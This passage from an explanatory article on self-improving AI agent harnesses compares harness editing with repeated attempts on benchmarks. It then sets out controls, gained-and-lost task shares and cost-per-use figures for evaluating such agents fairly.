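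The edits help explain this. When the system edited a harness for each task, it mostly wrote down facts about that task, such as which version of a proof-checking program to install or how a dataset stores its text. A competent agent can find these facts during a single attempt. The hardest tasks stayed unsolved because they depended on the model's reasoning.

The comparison with repeated attempts shows which method makes better use of a fixed budget, while the split into old and new tasks shows whether the harness helps on new work. Repeated attempts make better use of the budget on these 89 tasks, but the user has to run them again for every new task. A harness can be copied without building it again, so it could still be worth having if it helped on new tasks, but in these experiments it did not.

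### Where editing the harness helped

Editing the harness helped when the task was long and unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues tested agents on 25 puzzle games from ARC-AGI-3, in which the agent has to discover the rules by playing and scores more for using fewer actions. With a limit of 2,000 actions per game, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could write its own notes, skills and tools. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 21.1 and 38.2 in the same two setups.

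In one game, Terra kept misreading small symbols. When it could save only notes, it cleared one of six levels before the run ended after 1,415 actions. When it could also write tools, it made one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel and cleared all six levels in 256 actions. Across the games, each tool was used about ten times, so writing it soon saved more effort than it took. Each harness was specific to one game, like Live-SWE-agent's tools, so the results support the claim that an agent can adapt within a task, but not that it gets better from one game to the next.

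*TTHE* (2026) reports a large gain on BIRD, a benchmark of database questions. The fixed harness answered 12% correctly, and a vote over repeated answers reached 16%. The evolved harness reached 50% in the best of several settings and at least 38% in the others the paper lists. A starting score of 12% leaves far more room for a better harness to improve results than the starting score of roughly 70% on Terminal-Bench.

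Other results on new tasks are mixed. In *Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (2026), two earlier harness evolution methods scored below the starting harness in half of 24 comparisons, by about ten points in the worst case. The paper's own method was the best or tied for the best in eight of its twelve comparisons.

### Three controls

The first control is a frozen copy of the agent, which gets the same tasks, tools, feedback and budget as the changing agent but doesn't keep the change. Without this copy, an evaluator can't separate the effect of the change from the effect of extra attempts. The budget has to include the compute the agent uses while working with the change, because an instruction to check everything twice, for example, may help only by making the agent work longer. It should also include the compute used to find the change. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) counts the tokens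 used for both editing and testing, and compares methods by their scores over the whole budget, which rewards a method that finds a good agent early.

The second control is to use separate tasks for making changes, selecting them and judging the result. Selection needs its own tasks because it exaggerates a score even when no edit has any effect. The best of several noisy scores is partly luck, as with the runtime ranks in EvoCodeBench. A random split may not be enough for repository issues, because two issues can involve the same file or the same kind of bug. Zhou and colleagues recommend splitting by repository, date or type of defect.

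Many studies still evaluate agents on the same Terminal-Bench tasks they used for selection. *Task-CoEvolve* (2026) follows earlier work in reporting that score as the final result. *DarwinX* (2026) also searches and scores on the same 89 tasks, but it discloses this and uses other benchmarks to test how much of the gain carries over.

The third control is to repeat the experiment with the tasks in several shuffled orders, because the order can affect how well a learning agent does. If the last tasks happen to be easier, its success rate will rise without any learning, though a frozen copy working in the same order would reveal that. A lucky order can also place a useful lesson just before the tasks that need it, and an early mistake may have lasting effects. Zhou and colleagues describe a study in which removing harmful skills recovered only part of the loss, because their errors had already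 spread to later skills. However, when the tasks come from real repositories, shuffling may let an agent learn from a fix that developers made after the issue it is being tested on.

The editing process also varies from run to run. Lin and colleagues report a single campaign of ten rounds, so another campaign might have ended well above or below 77.0%. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) treats each full campaign as one observation and runs most of its methods three times. It then freezes the resulting agents and tests them on two more benchmarks.

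### Tasks gained and lost

An average can hide what an update breaks, just as a final pass rate can hide the programs that a revision breaks. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend two figures:

share gained = (tasks that only the updated agent solves) / (all tasks)

share lost = (tasks that only the old agent solves) / (all tasks)

The change in the success rate is the share of tasks gained minus the share lost. The survey calls the share lost a regression rate. It is a share of all tasks, whereas the regression rate for revisions is a share of only the programs that were correct before revision.

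Suppose an agent solves 120 of 200 tasks. One update gains 6 tasks and loses none, while another gains 26 and loses 20. Either update brings the total to 126, an improvement of 3 percentage points. But the second gains 13% of all tasks and loses 10%, and the updated agent fails one in six of the tasks it used to solve. A user who relies on the agent for those tasks would be right to refuse the second update.

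Some of these changes will be due to chance. If the evaluator reruns a frozen copy of the old agent and it solves 15 tasks it had failed and fails 15 it had solved, the second update probably didn't cause most of the losses seen after it. The evaluator should therefore run each agent several times per task and compare the updated agent's losses with the frozen copy's.

Lin and colleagues' results show that a small net gain can hide larger gains and losses. On SWE-bench Verified, the new harness solved a net two more issues, but the figures for individual repositories imply that it solved at least six new ones and failed at least four that had been solved before. Over the nine rounds on Terminal-Bench 2, it made about 52 fixes and 45 regressions, so the regressions cancelled out most of the apparent progress.

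### Cost per use

Finding a change can be expensive, but the agent may use it many times. Zhou and colleagues spread the cost over those uses:

cost per use = (cost of making the change) / (number of uses) + (cost of running the agent once)

*Task-CoEvolve* reports that a full search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with GPT-5.6 Luna took 890 trials, 22.2 hours and $117. Suppose the resulting harness solves as many tasks as the old one but cuts the cost of running the agent by 12%, from $0.50 to $0.44 per task. These running costs are invented, but AHE saved the same percentage of tokens on SWE-bench Verified.

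| Uses | Search cost per use | Running cost | Total per use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $1.17 | $0.44 | $1.61 |
| 1,950 | $0.06 | $0.44 | $0.50 |
| 10,000 | $0.01 | $0.44 | $0.45 |

The search pays for itself after 1,950 tasks. A large company might complete that many in a day, while a single developer might not reach that number before a new model makes the harness obsolete. Xia and colleagues cite a cost of about $22,000 for one run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own source code. At the same saving of six cents per task, recovering that cost would take almost 370,000 tasks.

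Live-SWE-agent has no such cost to recover, because it writes its tools during each task and its running cost already includes them. For the same reason, its cost per use never falls. It could save some of that cost by keeping the editor and search tool that it repeatedly writes, but it would then need the same tests on new tasks as AHE.
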